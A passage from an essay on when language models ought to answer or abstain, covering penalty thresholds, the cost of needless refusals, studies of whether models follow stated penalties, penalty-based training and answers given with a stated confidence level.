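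A model could instead estimate L from the question, since a made-up meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) assigned a separate L to each of 15,000 questions. They gave language models four questions at a time and had them pick the one where a failure would have the most serious consequences and the one where it would have the least. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with a ranking based on the judgements of 25 people, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

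Estimating L while answering is harder. When Lei and colleagues asked four models to assess each question's risk before answering, three scored lower than with a simple hint about refusing. The stakes may also be unclear from a question's wording, since a hospital and a quiz player could ask for a birthday in the same words.

Silence can also cost more for some people than for others. Lei and colleagues include this by giving an unnecessary refusal a cost C, which lowers the threshold to:

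p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

When L is 9, a guess needs 90% confidence for a voter who can easily find the official election website, because C is near zero. For a voter who can't find or read the site, C might be 2, which lowers the threshold to 70%. If C is as large as L, any guess is at least as good as no answer. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) recommends setting the tolerable error rate by the ratio between the harm of a wrong answer and the harm of abstaining. The limit should be stricter where abstaining does little harm, such as in picking out medical terms, and looser for answering customers' questions.

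Zong and colleagues describe someone who has had an accident and asks a friend about the deadline for filing a claim. A friend who has only watched lawyer shows should say "I don't know". A friend who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the person can't afford a lawyer. A corporate lawyer answering outside their field could break professional rules. A chatbot often can't tell whether its user has anyone else to ask, so the organisation that deploys it, such as a hospital or a court, may be better placed than the developer to choose L.

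### Whether models act on a stated penalty

Choosing L helps little if the model ignores it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100, and the models almost never abstained, even on very hard questions. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found much the same in 11 leading models of the time, which typically abstained on less than 1% of questions. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the penalty rose, though not enough. The prompts in that test offered a reward for abstaining, which Zong and colleagues found more effective than a penalty for errors.

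A model may abstain more without following the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with a threshold of 75%. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have produced more abstentions, but their share fell by 0.8 percentage points with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it.

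The flat rate could mean the models gave nearly all their answers less than a 50% chance of being right. To test whether they could apply a threshold, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked them whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, the higher threshold raised their abstentions by only about three points.

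Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Wang and colleagues used the models' stated confidence this way on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. At penalties of 10 or more, all ten models scored higher than when they chose whether to answer, but still below zero, because they were too confident in wrong answers. Moon first adjusted the models' confidence using questions with known answers. When Moon took that adjustment from one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set about more obscure subjects, the software did worse than always abstaining at the 75% threshold.

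Training with a penalty has worked better, at least on problems that software can check. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on competition mathematics, giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. With L at 0, the model got 11.4% of the problems wrong and almost never abstained. With L at 10, it got 2.75% wrong and abstained on 34%. If a wrong answer in actual use deserves a 10-point penalty, the model trained with L at 10 scores about 35 points per 100 problems and the one trained with L at 0 scores about −25. If it deserves a 1-point penalty, the model trained with L at 0 scores higher, about 77 to 60.

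They also trained a single model on a range of penalties, stating the penalty in each prompt. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it didn't match the models they had trained for one penalty each. A developer using this method to serve both the programmer and the lawyer might therefore need two models.

### Answers with a stated confidence

A chatbot could also state its confidence with each answer and let the user decide whether to rely on it. Suppose half its answers are 95% likely to be right and the other half 65%, so that 80% are right overall. The table shows the average gain per question for users who know these figures and act on them.

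| What the chatbot does | User with L = 1 | User with L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers, without stating confidence | 0.60 | 0 |
| Answers only when at least 90% sure | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Always answers and states its confidence | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The user with an L of 9 can't use the unmarked answers, because 80% is too low, and the user with an L of 1 loses useful answers when the chatbot withholds its weaker ones. Only the hedged answers give both users their best result, and nobody has to choose L for them. We would expect this from Good's theorem, since an accurate confidence level is also free information.

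Models' stated confidence is often inaccurate. In a pilot test for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had to pick the court ruling that fitted a legal text, or abstain if none did. When no option was correct, it picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. A lawyer who relied on answers with at least 90% confidence would have acted on many of those wrong picks. Rejecting every answer below 90% confidence removed many of the errors, but finding a cutoff that works requires testing the model on questions with known answers.

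Readers may also ignore warnings of low confidence. Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding a doubtful answer from such readers may be better than giving it. Even a reader who notices the warning may later remember the claim without it.

In the example, a user with an L of 9 who acts on every answer, whatever its stated confidence, loses an average of 1.0 per question. When the chatbot has equal numbers of both kinds of user, hedging beats withholding the weaker answers only if fewer than 12% of the users with an L of 9 ignore the stated confidence. The 12% limit assumes that a right answer is worth the same to everyone. If it is worth more to the users with the higher L, the limit is lower.
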